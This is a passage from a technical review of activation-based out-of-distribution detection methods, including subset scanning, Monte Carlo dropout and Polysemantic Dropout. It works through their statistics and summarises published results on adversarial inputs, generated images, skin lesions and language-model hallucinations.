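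Computing separate statistics for each class can help detect when a unit fails to activate as it normally would. Suppose a unit averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 for one class in ten and outputs zero for the others. Over all classes, its mean is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 0.62, so an output of zero has a z-score of only −0.3. If the classifier predicts the class that normally activates the unit, the same output has a z-score of −4 under that class's statistics.

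## Searching for the most anomalous subset

Extreme selection requires a cutoff or a number of units, and the best value depends on OOD inputs not yet seen. Subset scanning makes this choice separately for each input by finding the subset of units with the highest anomaly score, whatever its size. *Deep Mining* (Speakman, Cintas and colleagues, 2020) applied the technique to neural network activations. It comes from anomalous pattern detection, a field concerned with finding things like disease outbreaks in large datasets.

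### Empirical p-values

The scan starts by converting each activation to an empirical p-value, the share of reference activations that are at least as extreme. With M reference inputs, the usual formula for unit i is

pᵢ(x) = (1 + number of reference activations of unit i that are ≥ aᵢ(x)) / (M + 1)

If 3 of 99 reference activations are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. Adding 1 to both counts keeps the p-value above zero when the new activation is the highest.

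For an ID input, the new activation is equally likely to take any rank among the reference activations. If there are no ties, the p-value is therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the unit's distribution. Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2020) chose p-values in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error* because the activations in their networks were highly skewed and sometimes had two peaks. In the earlier example of a heavy-tailed unit, the rare activation of 10 has a z-score of about 10 but a p-value of about 0.01.

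The p-value can't fall below 1/(M + 1), so an activation just above the reference maximum gets the same p-value as one a hundred times higher. The detector also has to store all M reference activations for each unit, which takes far more memory than storing a mean and a standard deviation.

ReLU units produce many ties at zero. If a unit is zero for 90% of reference inputs and for the new input, its p-value is 1, because every reference activation is at least as high. *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that ties bias p-values upwards in this way. In *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) instead draw the p-value at random from the range that the tie covers, here from 0.1 to 1. This makes the p-values uniform again, but the same input can get different scores on different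 runs.

The formula above gives a small p-value only to unusually high activations. Counting the reference activations at or below the new one would detect unusually low activations instead, and a two-tailed p-value detects both. Most of the experiments described below counted only high activations, and this choice affects their results.

### The Berk–Jones statistic

A scan statistic measures whether a subset of units has more small p-values than chance would produce. It is non-parametric if it makes no assumption about the distribution of the activations. Suppose a subset contains N units, and N_α of them have p-values at or below a level α. On an ID input, the expected number is αN. The Berk–Jones statistic compares the observed share with the expected one:

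φ(α, N_α, N) = N · KL(N_α/N, α)

KL(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Bernoulli distributions with probabilities x and y. For independent units, φ is the log of the ratio between the likelihood of the observed count if each p-value has probability N_α/N of falling at or below α and its likelihood if that probability is α. φ is zero when N_α/N equals α. It would also be positive for a subset with too few small p-values, but the scan looks only for subsets with too many.

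The score of a subset is the highest value of φ over all levels α, or sometimes only over levels up to a limit α_max. The scan searches for the subset with the highest score.

### Sorting instead of searching

A layer of 1,000 units has 2^1,000 subsets, or about 10^301. The search is still easy because, for a given α, all that matters about a unit is whether its p-value is at or below α. As long as the share of such units in the subset exceeds α, adding another one raises the Berk–Jones score, and adding a unit with a p-value above α lowers it.

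For example, suppose six units have p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. At α = 0.04, the first three units score 3 ln 25 = 9.7. Adding the fourth unit lowers the score to 7.4, and adding the last two as well lowers it to 5.6. The best subset at this level is therefore all the units with p-values of at most 0.04.

The same holds at every level, and the subset changes only when α passes one of the p-values. The detector can therefore sort the p-values and score the smallest one, the smallest two, and so on. For the six units, this gives:

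| Units in the subset | α | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 × ln 100 = 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 2 × ln 50 = 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 3 × ln 25 = 9.7 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 4 × ln 3.33 = 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 5 × ln 1.67 = 2.6 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 6 × ln 1.11 = 0.6 |

The first three units win. Six evaluations were enough to find the best of 63 non-empty subsets, and the result is exact.

This is an instance of the linear-time subset scanning property, which the computer scientist Daniel Neill introduced in 2012 for spatial data. A score has this property if the elements can be ranked so that the highest-scoring subset always consists of the top k elements, for some k. "Linear" describes only the number of subsets to score, since sorting d units takes on the order of d log d steps.

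### The cutoff for a single input

Every subset in the table consists entirely of units at or below α. N_α therefore equals N, the divergence becomes ln(1/α), and the whole scan amounts to maximising

N_α ln(1/α)

where N_α now counts all the units in the layer with p-values at or below α. This is extreme selection with a cutoff chosen from the data. If α were fixed, the factor ln(1/α) would be constant, and the score would rank inputs exactly as an exceedance count does.

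The scan often chooses a poor cutoff. On an ID input with d independent units, about αd p-values fall at or below α, so the score at that level is about αd ln(1/α), which is highest at α = 1/e, or about 0.37. With 1,000 units, the scan therefore typically selects more than a third of them on an ID input and returns a score of roughly 370.

A sparse shift hardly changes which subset the scan selects. In the earlier example, ten of 1,000 units shift by 3 standard deviations. About 8 units then lie beyond 3 standard deviations, where the two-tailed p-value is 0.0027, and as a subset they score only 8 × 5.9 = 47. The scan still selects the large subset at α ≈ 0.37, where the ten affected units add about 6 to a count that normally varies by 15. The separation is about 0.4, compared with 3.0 for a simple count of units beyond 3 standard deviations. With 1,000 reference inputs, about 54 units would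 have to exceed every reference activation for a small subset to reach a score of 370.

This happens because the search discards the units that respond normally, and their number is needed to judge whether 370 small p-values are many or few. The original Berk–Jones test keeps all the units in N, so a count of 370 at α = 0.37 scores practically zero, while 8 units at α = 0.0027 score 3.4. With all the units included, the statistic is close to higher criticism.

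The scan detects a dense shift more easily. If all 1,000 units shift by 0.3 standard deviations, the separation is about 1.4, close to the best separation among the counts compared earlier. An unconstrained scan of one input therefore mostly tests for dense shifts, although its name suggests a search for a few abnormal units.

### Limits on α, calibration and connected subsets

In *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs*, Wang, Neill and Chen (2022) study this kind of search in networks of places or people, where the scan may only choose connected groups of nodes. They simulated uniform p-values on four kinds of graph, and the expected top scores ranged from 132 to 2,677 even though there was no anomaly to find. A real anomaly has to score higher than this to be detected, so the scan misses subtle ones. The highest scores came from the largest α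 they tried and from groups that contained almost every node with a small p-value. A scan of hidden units has the same problems, and no connectivity requirement limits which units it can choose.

One remedy is to lower α_max. With α_max at 0.01, the ID score in the example with 1,000 units falls from about 370 to 46, and the separation for the sparse shift rises from 0.4 to about 2. But the scan then usually picks a level close to the limit, so the engineer is again choosing a cutoff in advance. Akinwande, Cintas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, set α_max to 0.5, which is too high to have this effect. ReLU ties can impose a lower limit unintentionally, because a unit that is positive on 10% of reference inputs has a p-value that is either about 0.1 or less, or 1.

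Wang and colleagues instead recalibrate the statistic by replacing α, the expected share of small p-values, with α′, the largest share that a connected group of the same size would contain by chance. They estimate α′ by redrawing all the p-values at random 200 times and repeating the search each time. They report that this finds anomalous groups more accurately.

For hidden units without a graph, α′ would be about αd/N when the subset has at least αd units. This removes the advantage that large α has on average. However, the number of small p-values varies most by chance at moderate α, so a few extreme units could still be missed.

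A third option is to restrict which subsets the scan searches. Wang and colleagues require connected groups because a disease outbreak affects neighbouring counties. A scan of hidden units could similarly require units from neighbouring positions in an image. This excludes most chance combinations, but sorting no longer finds the best subset, and the known exact algorithm for connected groups takes exponential time in the worst case.

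### Scanning a group of inputs

Scanning several inputs together also constrains the subset, because the same units must respond abnormally to many inputs. In *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content*, Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2021) arrange the p-values in a table with one row per input and one column per unit, then search for the set of rows and set of columns whose shared cells have the highest score.

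Sorting can't solve this in one step, because the best units depend on the chosen inputs, and the best inputs depend on the chosen units. The algorithm therefore alternates:

1. Start with a random set of units.
2. For each of several levels α, rank the inputs by the share of their p-values below α at those units. Keep the best-scoring top group.
3. Hold those inputs fixed and choose the best units in the same way.
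4. Repeat until the score stops rising.

Neither step can lower the score, so the algorithm always stops, but it can stop at a local maximum. Suppose inputs 1 and 2 have p-values of 0.05 at units A and B, inputs 3, 4 and 5 have p-values of 0.05 at units C, D and E, and every other p-value is 0.9. If the search starts with units A and B, the best inputs are 1 and 2, and the best units for those inputs are again A and B, so the search stops with a score of 4 ln 20 = 12.0. The other block scores 9 ln 20 = 27.0, but the search can't reach it from there by changing only the inputs or only the units at each step. Cintas and colleagues repeat the search from several random starting points to make missing a higher-scoring subset less likely.

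A group scan can detect a pattern too weak to stand out in any single input. In Speakman and colleagues' experiment with adversarial CIFAR-10 images, detection improved as the share of altered images in the group increased. But a group scan needs a batch of inputs, and it works best when the anomalous ones share a cause, so it doesn't make an isolated OOD input easier to detect.

### Adversarial images and speech

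Most single-input tests of subset scanning use adversarial inputs. In 2020, Cintas and colleagues scanned autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The reference set contained 7,000 clean images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They tested the scan on 1,500 other clean images and 1,500 adversarial images, all of which had fooled a separate classifier.

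Akinwande and colleagues scanned two speech-recognition networks, DeepSpeech and Lingvo. The adversarial attacks altered recordings almost inaudibly to make the network transcribe a sentence the attacker chose. For DeepSpeech, the reference set had 800 clean recordings, and the test set had 200 clean and 90 adversarial ones.

Both studies scanned one layer at a time. The table gives the AUROC of the best and worst layers they report:

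| Network and data | Best layer | Worst layer |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, clothing | 97.2% | 34.2% |
| Autoencoder, digits | 100% | 22.8% |
| DeepSpeech, Common Voice recordings | 97.3% | 15.8% |
| DeepSpeech, LibriSpeech recordings | 98.2% | 3.8% |
| Lingvo, LibriSpeech recordings | 75.5% | 47.9% |

The autoencoder figures are for one attack, the Basic Iterative Method, which changes each pixel by at most 1% of its range. In both autoencoders, the first layers did best for all four attacks tested.

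A layer with an AUROC of 3.8% still holds information about which recordings are adversarial, because reversing the score would give 96.2%. Adversarial recordings evidently produced fewer high activations in that layer than clean ones did, so a scan for high activations ranked them as especially normal. Cintas and colleagues suggest that the middle of an autoencoder maps adversarial images back to the expected distribution, which would explain an AUROC near 50% but not one of 23%. A two-tailed p-value might detect these shifts, though neither study tried one.

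The engineer therefore has to know which layer to scan. If they pick the layer that gives the best results on adversarial inputs, those results will be too optimistic. The early layers of an autoencoder may be a reasonable default. For DeepSpeech, the best layer was the same on both sets of recordings, but Akinwande and colleagues leave how to choose a layer for future work.

Cintas and colleagues also scanned the reconstruction errors of individual pixels, which more directly tests whether choosing a subset helps. On digits, the scan had an AUROC of at least 98.3% for every attack, while the average error over all pixels had an AUROC between 57.4% and 75.1%. On clothing, the scan was only 2 to 12 points better than the average. Some of the gain may come from the p-values rather than from choosing a subset, because the scan compares each pixel's error with reference errors for that pixel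 and the plain average does not.

Detection got worse when the autoencoder's training data included adversarial images. With 1% adversarial images, the first layer's AUROC on clothing fell from 96.4% to 90.9%, and with 9% it fell to 82.3%. Attacks that changed pixels less were also harder to detect. On CIFAR-10 images, which are more varied, the scan's AUROC was 99.7% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, but 75.5% when the limit was 10%. An attacker who knows about the scan could also try to keep the p-values uniform. Akinwande and colleagues expect this to take an enormous amount of computation, but they did not test it.

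### Computer-generated faces and digits

In the 2021 study, Cintas and colleagues used the scan to detect images made by generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The researchers applied the scan to the discriminator's hidden units, using real images as the reference set. Because the generator had learned to imitate those reference images, these tests are neither adversarial nor standard OOD tests.

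For faces generated by a network called PGGAN, scanning single images distinguished generated images from real ones with an AUROC of 95.0%. Scanning groups of images distinguished groups that contained generated images from groups that contained none, with an AUROC of 99.9%, so the two figures are not directly comparable. FakeSpotter, an existing detector that reads neuron activations, was better than the group scan at picking out the generated PGGAN faces. Its precision (the share of flagged images that are generated) was 98.6%, compared with 94.1% for the group scan, and its recall (the share of generated images that are flagged) was 98.7%, compared with 90.0%. On real faces with edited attributes, the group scan did much better than FakeSpotter.

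Generated images are harder to detect when they make up a small share of the group. In PGGAN's best layers, precision fell from about 94% when half of the group was generated to less than 50% when a tenth was. Cintas and colleagues recommend scanning images individually in that case.

They also compared Berk–Jones with higher criticism on single digits from another GAN. The two did equally well in the first layer, but in the second convolutional layer, Berk–Jones reached 95.6% and higher criticism 66.1%. When every unit in the subset has a p-value at or below α, the higher criticism score becomes √(N(1 − α)/α), which grows very quickly as α shrinks. In the example with six p-values, higher criticism chooses the first unit alone. Its score depends mostly on the few smallest p-values, while Berk–Jones uses many moderate ones. The gap in the second convolutional layer therefore suggests that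 the generated digits shifted many units there slightly.

The linear-time search was not especially fast in practice. On a desktop computer, computing the p-values and scanning one convolutional layer took 62 seconds for one image and 249 seconds for 1,000 images scanned as a group. Most of the 62 seconds was therefore probably fixed overhead, which a better implementation might avoid.

*Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning* (2022) uses the group scan to look for units that respond differently when a generative model produces unusually creative outputs.

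### Skin lesions from new cameras and new diseases

The dermatology study by Kim and colleagues is the clearest test on natural OOD images. They scanned eight layers of their skin-lesion classifier, one image at a time. In some tests, they first altered every image with a version of ODIN's perturbation, at settings that reduced the AUROC of softmax confidence to 50%. "New equipment" in the table refers to the phone and camera pictures of 198 diseases:

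| Score | New equipment | Dermatofibroma | Vascular lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 74.4% | 80.9% | 73.2% |
| Scan of the softmax outputs | 68.2% | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| Scan of the global pooling layer | 62.7% | 37.4% | 57.9% |
| Scan of the first convolutional layer | 41.6% | 50.9% | 62.5% |
| Same layer, images perturbed | 85.4% | 47.6% | 39.8% |
| Sum over eight layers, images perturbed | 91.0% | 47.6% | 40.4% |

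The 91.0% for new equipment is a large improvement over softmax confidence. But without the perturbation, none of the scans in the table beat softmax, so the scan alone does not explain the gain. Kim and colleagues also chose the perturbation settings using the OOD images, which they needed to find where softmax confidence stops working. An engineer without OOD examples couldn't choose the settings this way.

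Scanning hidden units failed for the two unseen diseases. The only scan that came close to matching softmax confidence used the seven softmax outputs, which are not hidden units. Kim and colleagues suggest that the perturbation blurs the features that distinguish diseases. But the pooling layer did badly without any perturbation, so this blurring can't be the whole explanation.

Adding the scores of all eight layers may also give too much weight to the largest layers, because the Berk–Jones score of an ordinary input grows with the number of units. For the unseen diseases, the sum did almost exactly as well as the first convolutional layer alone. Comparing each layer's score with that layer's scores on ID inputs before adding across layers would put the layers on the same scale.

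Kim and colleagues also compared results by skin tone, which they estimated from the colour of healthy skin in each image. For new equipment, the summed scan's AUROC was 92.3% on dark skin and 89.3% on light skin. They found a similar pattern in 13 of 18 comparisons, although some groups had only nine or ten images of dark skin. They suspect the cause is the shortage of dark skin in the training data. The higher AUROC may not benefit these patients, because a detector that responds partly to skin tone may also raise more false alarms for dark-skinned patients with familiar diseases. The study did not measure this, since it divided only the OOD images by skin tone.

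### True and false statements in language models

Rateike and colleagues looked for signs of factual errors in the hidden units of two language models, BERT and the larger OPT 6.7B. The reference set contained true statements such as "Nakuru is a city in Kenya". Each test set had 800 statements, 10% of them false, such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya". The researchers call the false statements hallucinations, although the models did not generate them. A false sentence about a city is unusual compared with this reference set, but it may not be OOD for a model trained on vast amounts of text.

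A group scan searched for statements that looked anomalous together. It scored subsets with higher criticism, because that statistic favours small subsets and few of the statements were false. The values of α ranged from 0.05 to 0.5, which prevents the score from depending on a handful of tiny p-values.

Unlike the earlier studies, they allowed for shifts in both directions. One version scans for high activations and for low activations separately and flags every statement that either scan selects. Another uses two-tailed p-values, removes the statements it finds, and repeats the scan until it has done so three times. They compared both with a supervised classifier trained on 1,739 false statements, tested on a topic it had not seen. The results for two layers of OPT, averaged over ten test sets, were:

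| Layer and method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, separate high and low scans | 45.0% | 60.5% |
| Layer 20, repeated two-tailed scans | 16.0% | 73.4% |
| Layer 20, supervised classifier | 33.0% | 74.2% |
| Layer 24, separate high and low scans | 69.3% | 41.8% |
| Layer 24, repeated two-tailed scans | 14.9% | 68.5% |
| Layer 24, supervised classifier | 27.4% | 75.2% |

Flagging statements at random would give a precision of 10%. The separate scans did much better, and were more precise than the classifier even though they used no false statements. However, they missed more of the errors. The 69.3% is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 27 points between test sets. The repeated two-tailed scans were little better than chance because they flagged nearly half of all statements.

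On BERT, every method had a precision between 6.5% and 12.8%. Rateike and colleagues conclude that BERT hardly represents whether a statement is true. The supervised classifier's equally poor result is consistent with that conclusion.

Each test set contained 80 false statements of the same simple kind, which favours a group scan. The experiment doesn't show whether a scan could flag a single false statement as a user types it.

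## Switching random units off and watching the output

The detectors described so far read the activations of some units and leave the network unchanged. Another approach switches units off by setting their activations to zero, then measures how the output changes. This needs no reference statistics for individual units, but the detector has to run the network again for every set of units it switches off.

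### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout was introduced as a training method that sets a random share of the units to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on. The paper's method, Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, passes the same input through the network T times, each time with a new random mask (the set of units to switch off), and measures how much the outputs vary.

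Gal and Ghahramani show that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Each dropout mask then gives one function that is plausible given the training data. These functions should agree near the training data and may disagree far from it.

For a classifier, a common score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

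S(x) = H(average of p₁, …, p_T) − average of H(p₁), …, H(p_T)

Here p_t is the vector of class probabilities under mask t, and H(p) = −Σ p ln p is its entropy. If two masks give the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5), and the score is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy, or 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both masks give (0.5, 0.5), the score is zero because the two outputs are identical, even though each is uncertain. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) applies this score to individual tokens (words or parts of words) in a language model, using 100 masks that each drop 10% of the units.

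Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the method by passing 12 rotated images of a handwritten 1 through a digit classifier 100 times each, with random units switched off on each pass. For two intermediate rotations, the classifier predicted 5, but its softmax output varied widely between passes.

Computation grows in proportion to T, the number of passes. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their plots for a regression task, but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. The passes can run in parallel, which saves time but not computation. If dropout affects only the last layer, as in the digit classifier, the detector can compute the earlier layers once and repeat only the last one.

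### What the variation between masks measures

Suppose a logit is the sum of contributions c₁, …, c_d from the last layer's units, where each contribution is an activation times a weight. Each mask keeps a unit with probability q and divides the kept contributions by q, so the logit stays the same on average. Its variance over masks is

((1 − q)/q) × (c₁² + … + c_d²)

With q = 0.5, a logit of 10 has a standard deviation of 1 if it is the sum of 100 contributions of 0.1, and 5 if it is the sum of four contributions of 2.5. MC dropout can therefore distinguish two inputs with identical logits, which softmax confidence can't. But it measures whether the evidence for an answer depends on a few units, not whether those units behave abnormally. If an OOD input supports a wrong class through many small contributions, the output varies little and the input can be mistaken for in-distribution.

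In image classification, the extra passes have not always improved OOD detection. Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, compared MC dropout with the entropy of the ordinary softmax output, which takes one pass. The AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network and OOD dataset | MC dropout | Softmax entropy |
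|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 77.6% | 85.3% |
| VGG16, house numbers | 77.8% | 86.9% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 80.7% | 82.2% |
| ResNet50, house numbers | 83.8% | 85.8% |

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, compared MC dropout with the Mahalanobis distance on the same hidden layer of a language model. The Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC in all five tests with shifted inputs. For example, it reached 99% when the ID requests were about travel and the OOD requests about banking, while MC dropout reached 78%.

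Many large language models, including the LLaMA family, have no dropout layers. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) notes that the Bayesian justification therefore doesn't carry over naturally to them. Randomly dropping 1% of the outputs of some higher layers lowered a model's accuracy on commonsense questions from 70.1% to 67.5%, but adding small random noise did not lower it.

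### Polysemantic Dropout

Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, use a different measure, dropout tolerance, for language models fine-tuned for one field. An input's dropout tolerance is the smallest fraction of a layer's units whose removal changes the model's answer. They expect familiar questions to have a higher tolerance than OOD questions.

The name comes from polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated concepts. A network can represent more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units. This can also create redundancy, so that the answer stays the same when a few units are switched off. Gupta and colleagues hypothesise that a specialised model has more of this redundancy for questions in its own field.

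For each question, the detector works through one layer as follows:

1. Generate an answer with all units on, and list the layer's 30 most active units at the last token of that answer.
2. Switch off five units from the list and generate a new answer.
3. If the new answer means the same as the original, switch off five more and try again, up to the limit of 30.
4. When the meaning changes, divide the number of units switched off by the number in the layer.

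Unlike MC dropout, which switches off random units, this method chooses the 30 units with the highest raw activation for each input. Because it doesn't use z-scores, a unit that is always highly active is on the list for every question. According to a footnote, the list is in ascending order of activation, so the printed algorithm, which starts at the beginning, removes the weakest of the 30 first. The result is an upper estimate of the true tolerance, because another choice of units might change the answer sooner.

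Gupta and colleagues did not test random units, but removing 30 of them from one layer would probably change few answers. Thirty units are only 0.7% of a layer of 4,096, and dropping a random 1% of units in several layers had a modest effect on accuracy in the commonsense test.

Two answers can mean the same thing in different words, so a second language model compares their meanings. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4o. A smaller open model, LLaMA3-8B, worked about as well, with an AUROC of 79% compared with 77% for GPT-4o in a test on one layer. DeBERTa, an older language model, handled the medical terms poorly.

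### From dropout tolerance to a conformal p-value

The anomaly score is 1 minus the dropout tolerance, so it is higher when removing fewer units is enough to change the answer. The detector converts this score into an empirical p-value and flags the question if the p-value is below a chosen level ε, such as 0.05. The formula is the one that subset scanning uses for a single unit, but here it compares the detector's final score with the scores of held-out ID questions, called the calibration set. This procedure is essentially the usual threshold on held-out ID inputs, with a correction for their limited number.

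Gupta and colleagues repeat the procedure in layers 7, 15 and 22 and merge the three p-values by doubling their average. For p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the merged value is 0.04. Because the layers depend on each other, the average alone could fall below ε on more than a fraction ε of in-distribution questions. Doubling it keeps the false-alarm rate at or below ε for any kind of dependence.

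This p-value is coarse because units are removed five at a time. With a limit of 30 units, the tolerance in a layer can take only six values, so many questions have the same tolerance. If removing the first five units changes the model's answer on 20% of calibration questions, no p-value from that layer can be below 0.2. The false-alarm rate is still controlled, but that layer alone can't flag a question at ε = 0.05.

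### Results on two medical language models

Gupta and colleagues tested EYE-LLaMA, which answers questions about eye medicine, and MentaLLaMA, which analyses mental health in social media posts. Both derive from LLaMA 2. The ID data came from each model's own field. The OOD data were COVID-QA, which contains questions on scientific articles about COVID-19, and MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. For EYE-LLaMA, the researchers removed the eye questions from MedMCQA.

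They used 20% of the ID data for calibration and averaged over five random splits. The table gives the AUROCs:

| Score | EYE-LLaMA, COVID-QA | EYE-LLaMA, MedMCQA | MentaLLaMA, COVID-QA | MentaLLaMA, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, layer 7 | 53% | 54% | 73% | 72% |
| p-value, layer 7 | 77% | 83% | 93% | 94% |
| p-value, layer 15 | 61% | 79% | 78% | 78% |
| p-value, layer 22 | 56% | 68% | 74% | 73% |
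| Majority vote of three layers | 75% | 81% | 55% | 55% |
| Merged p-value | 83% | 91% | 95% | 96% |

Merging layers improved on the best single layer by 2 to 8 points. The method also worked when each model was tested with the other's in-distribution data as out-of-distribution data, with AUROCs of 82% for EYE-LLaMA and 93% for MentaLLaMA.

The large AUROC gap between the raw score and the p-value in layer 7 is puzzling. Within one layer, the p-value falls as the score rises, so both should rank questions in nearly the same order and have nearly the same AUROC. Gupta and colleagues do not explain the gap. It may come from different treatment of questions whose answers never change.

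Every comparison is with another version of the same method. The results don't show whether dropout tolerance detects OOD questions better than softmax confidence or the Mahalanobis distance, or whether removing the most active units works better than removing random ones.

The effect depends strongly on the layer. Removing up to 30 units from layer 7 changed 91% of EYE-LLaMA's answers to calibration questions, compared with 74% for layer 15 and 56% for layer 22. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) notes that most earlier work on MC dropout did not isolate the effect of where in the network dropout is applied.

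### What the conformal guarantee covers

The guarantee is that at most a share ε of ID inputs cause a false alarm, averaged over possible calibration sets. It requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The guarantee holds for any score distribution, even if the premise about dropout is false.

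In the tests, the false-alarm rate stayed below ε for EYE-LLaMA at every level up to 0.5, but exceeded it for MentaLLaMA at some of the higher levels. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to insufficient calibration data. However, the bound holds on average even for small calibration sets, so a lack of data doesn't fully explain the result.

Another possible cause is the treatment of unchanged answers. If removing units from a layer never changes the answer, the method leaves that layer out of the average. If this happens in all three layers, the method accepts the question. The merging theorem assumes a valid p-value from every layer, so it doesn't cover averages over a subset of layers that depends on the input. Giving unchanged answers the lowest anomaly score, and therefore a p-value of 1, would restore the guarantee.

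The guarantee also doesn't limit the false-alarm rate within each group of ID inputs. A detector could flag 1% of open questions and 9% of multiple-choice questions and still average 5% if the two groups were equally common.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the detector will catch any OOD inputs. A score drawn at random would satisfy it and detect only about 5% of them at ε = 0.05. Even a detector with a good AUROC can miss every OOD input. In one test by Li, Wang and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 84% but rejected no OOD inputs at a threshold calibrated for 5% false alarms. This can happen if every OOD input scores higher than 84% of ID inputs but lower than the top 5%. MC dropout had a lower AUROC in the same test, 74%, but rejected 32% of the OOD inputs.

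If users start to phrase their requests differently, the calibration data are no longer exchangeable with new inputs, and the guarantee no longer holds. Li, Wang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase familiar banking requests without changing what the customer wanted. With the same 5% setting, the Mahalanobis detector rejected practically all of the paraphrases. These rejections are correct if the detector is meant to find unusual wording, but they are false alarms if it should reject only requests that the service doesn't support.

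### When familiar questions do not tolerate more dropout

Dropout tolerance depends on both redundancy and the model's lead over the next best answer. Suppose the model's answer has a logit of 10, made up of equal contributions from 100 units, and removing those units doesn't affect the next best answer. The model's answer changes after 21 removals if the next best answer has a logit of 8, but after only three if that logit is 9.8, although the redundancy is the same. A familiar but difficult input, such as a post that only just suggests depression, can therefore look OOD.

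An easy OOD question can have the opposite problem. If the rival's logit is only 5, the answer stays the same even with all 30 units switched off. EYE-LLaMA may have learned the capital of France thoroughly before its specialised training, so its answer to a question about it could be just as stable, even though the question has nothing to do with eyes. If the detector accepted the question, the answer might be correct, but the detector would still have missed an OOD input.

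A model that gives the same answer to every unfamiliar question would also appear robust to switching units off, because its answer hardly depends on the input. Gupta and colleagues report that MentaLLaMA relates most OOD questions to mental health. The high AUROCs for MentaLLaMA suggest that this did not make its answers especially robust in their tests, but a model that always refused unfamiliar questions in the same words might be harder to monitor.

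The format of the answer also matters. In a subset of EYE-LLaMA's familiar questions, about 41% of those with the most easily changed answers were multiple-choice, compared with 10% of those whose answers changed only when the limit was 50 units. Choosing another option changes the meaning, while a longer answer can lose a detail and still count as the same. But a longer answer also has more places where removing units can introduce a contradiction, so length could make an answer either harder or easier to change.

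EYE-LLaMA's higher AUROC on MedMCQA may come partly from the format, since that dataset consists entirely of multiple-choice questions. Comparing familiar and OOD questions of the same format and similar answer length would separate the effect of format from that of unfamiliarity, but Gupta and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Repeated answers or a single pass

With three layers and six removal steps in each, Polysemantic Dropout can require 18 answers in addition to the original. If each answer has 100 tokens, the model generates up to 1,900 tokens instead of 100, and the second language model makes up to 18 comparisons. Stopping when the meaning changes saves some of this work. Generating the answers in parallel reduces the delay, but it uses more memory and prevents the detector from stopping early.

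Reading activations adds much less time. Li, Wang and colleagues measured 9.6 milliseconds for one pass through their language model and 10.0 milliseconds with a Mahalanobis score from a hidden layer. Their detector reads the activations at the last token of the request, so it can reject an OOD request before the model starts answering. Polysemantic Dropout needs a complete answer before it can choose which units to remove.

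## Measured accuracy and cost in large networks

None of the studies described here directly compares random and extreme selection using the same large network, the same number of units and the same inputs. The closest is *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026), which compares 16 selected directions with 16 random ones on ImageNet classifiers. Other studies either measure how accuracy and time change when a detector skips channels, or keep every unit and simplify the score.

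### Sixteen selected directions and sixteen random ones

Shin and Kim start with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct penultimate-layer activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is a weighted mixture of hidden units. For every class, they keep the 16 directions with the highest average activation over that class's training images. The detector measures a new input along the 16 directions for its predicted class, then computes the Mahalanobis distance in those directions using that class's mean and covariance.

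Each image could use its own most active directions, but these vary too much between images. In a vision transformer, the active sets of two images from the same class had a Jaccard similarity (shared directions divided by directions in either set) of about 0.09, so they shared only about a sixth of their active directions. A class then has no common coordinates in which to fit a small covariance matrix. Extreme selection with a joint score has the same problem.

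Using sixteen fixed directions makes it practical to store a separate covariance matrix for each class. ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, has 2,048 penultimate units, so full matrices for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 16.8 GB. The 16 × 16 matrices take 1 MB and the directions take another 131 MB.

Shin and Kim add half of this distance to the score of an existing detector, after putting both on the same scale. Near-OOD AUROC rose for all 18 detectors they tried, on all seven networks. For the length-normalised Mahalanobis distance on ResNet-50, it rose from 74.7% to 78.2%. Neither 16 random dictionary directions nor a random 16-dimensional subspace gave essentially any near-OOD gain.

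With only sixteen directions, the choice of directions matters a lot. This result doesn't carry over directly to extreme selection, because the directions here are the most active for a class on average, while extreme selection picks the most unusual ones for a given input. Sixteen is also far fewer than the 100 random channels that worked well in PaDiM.

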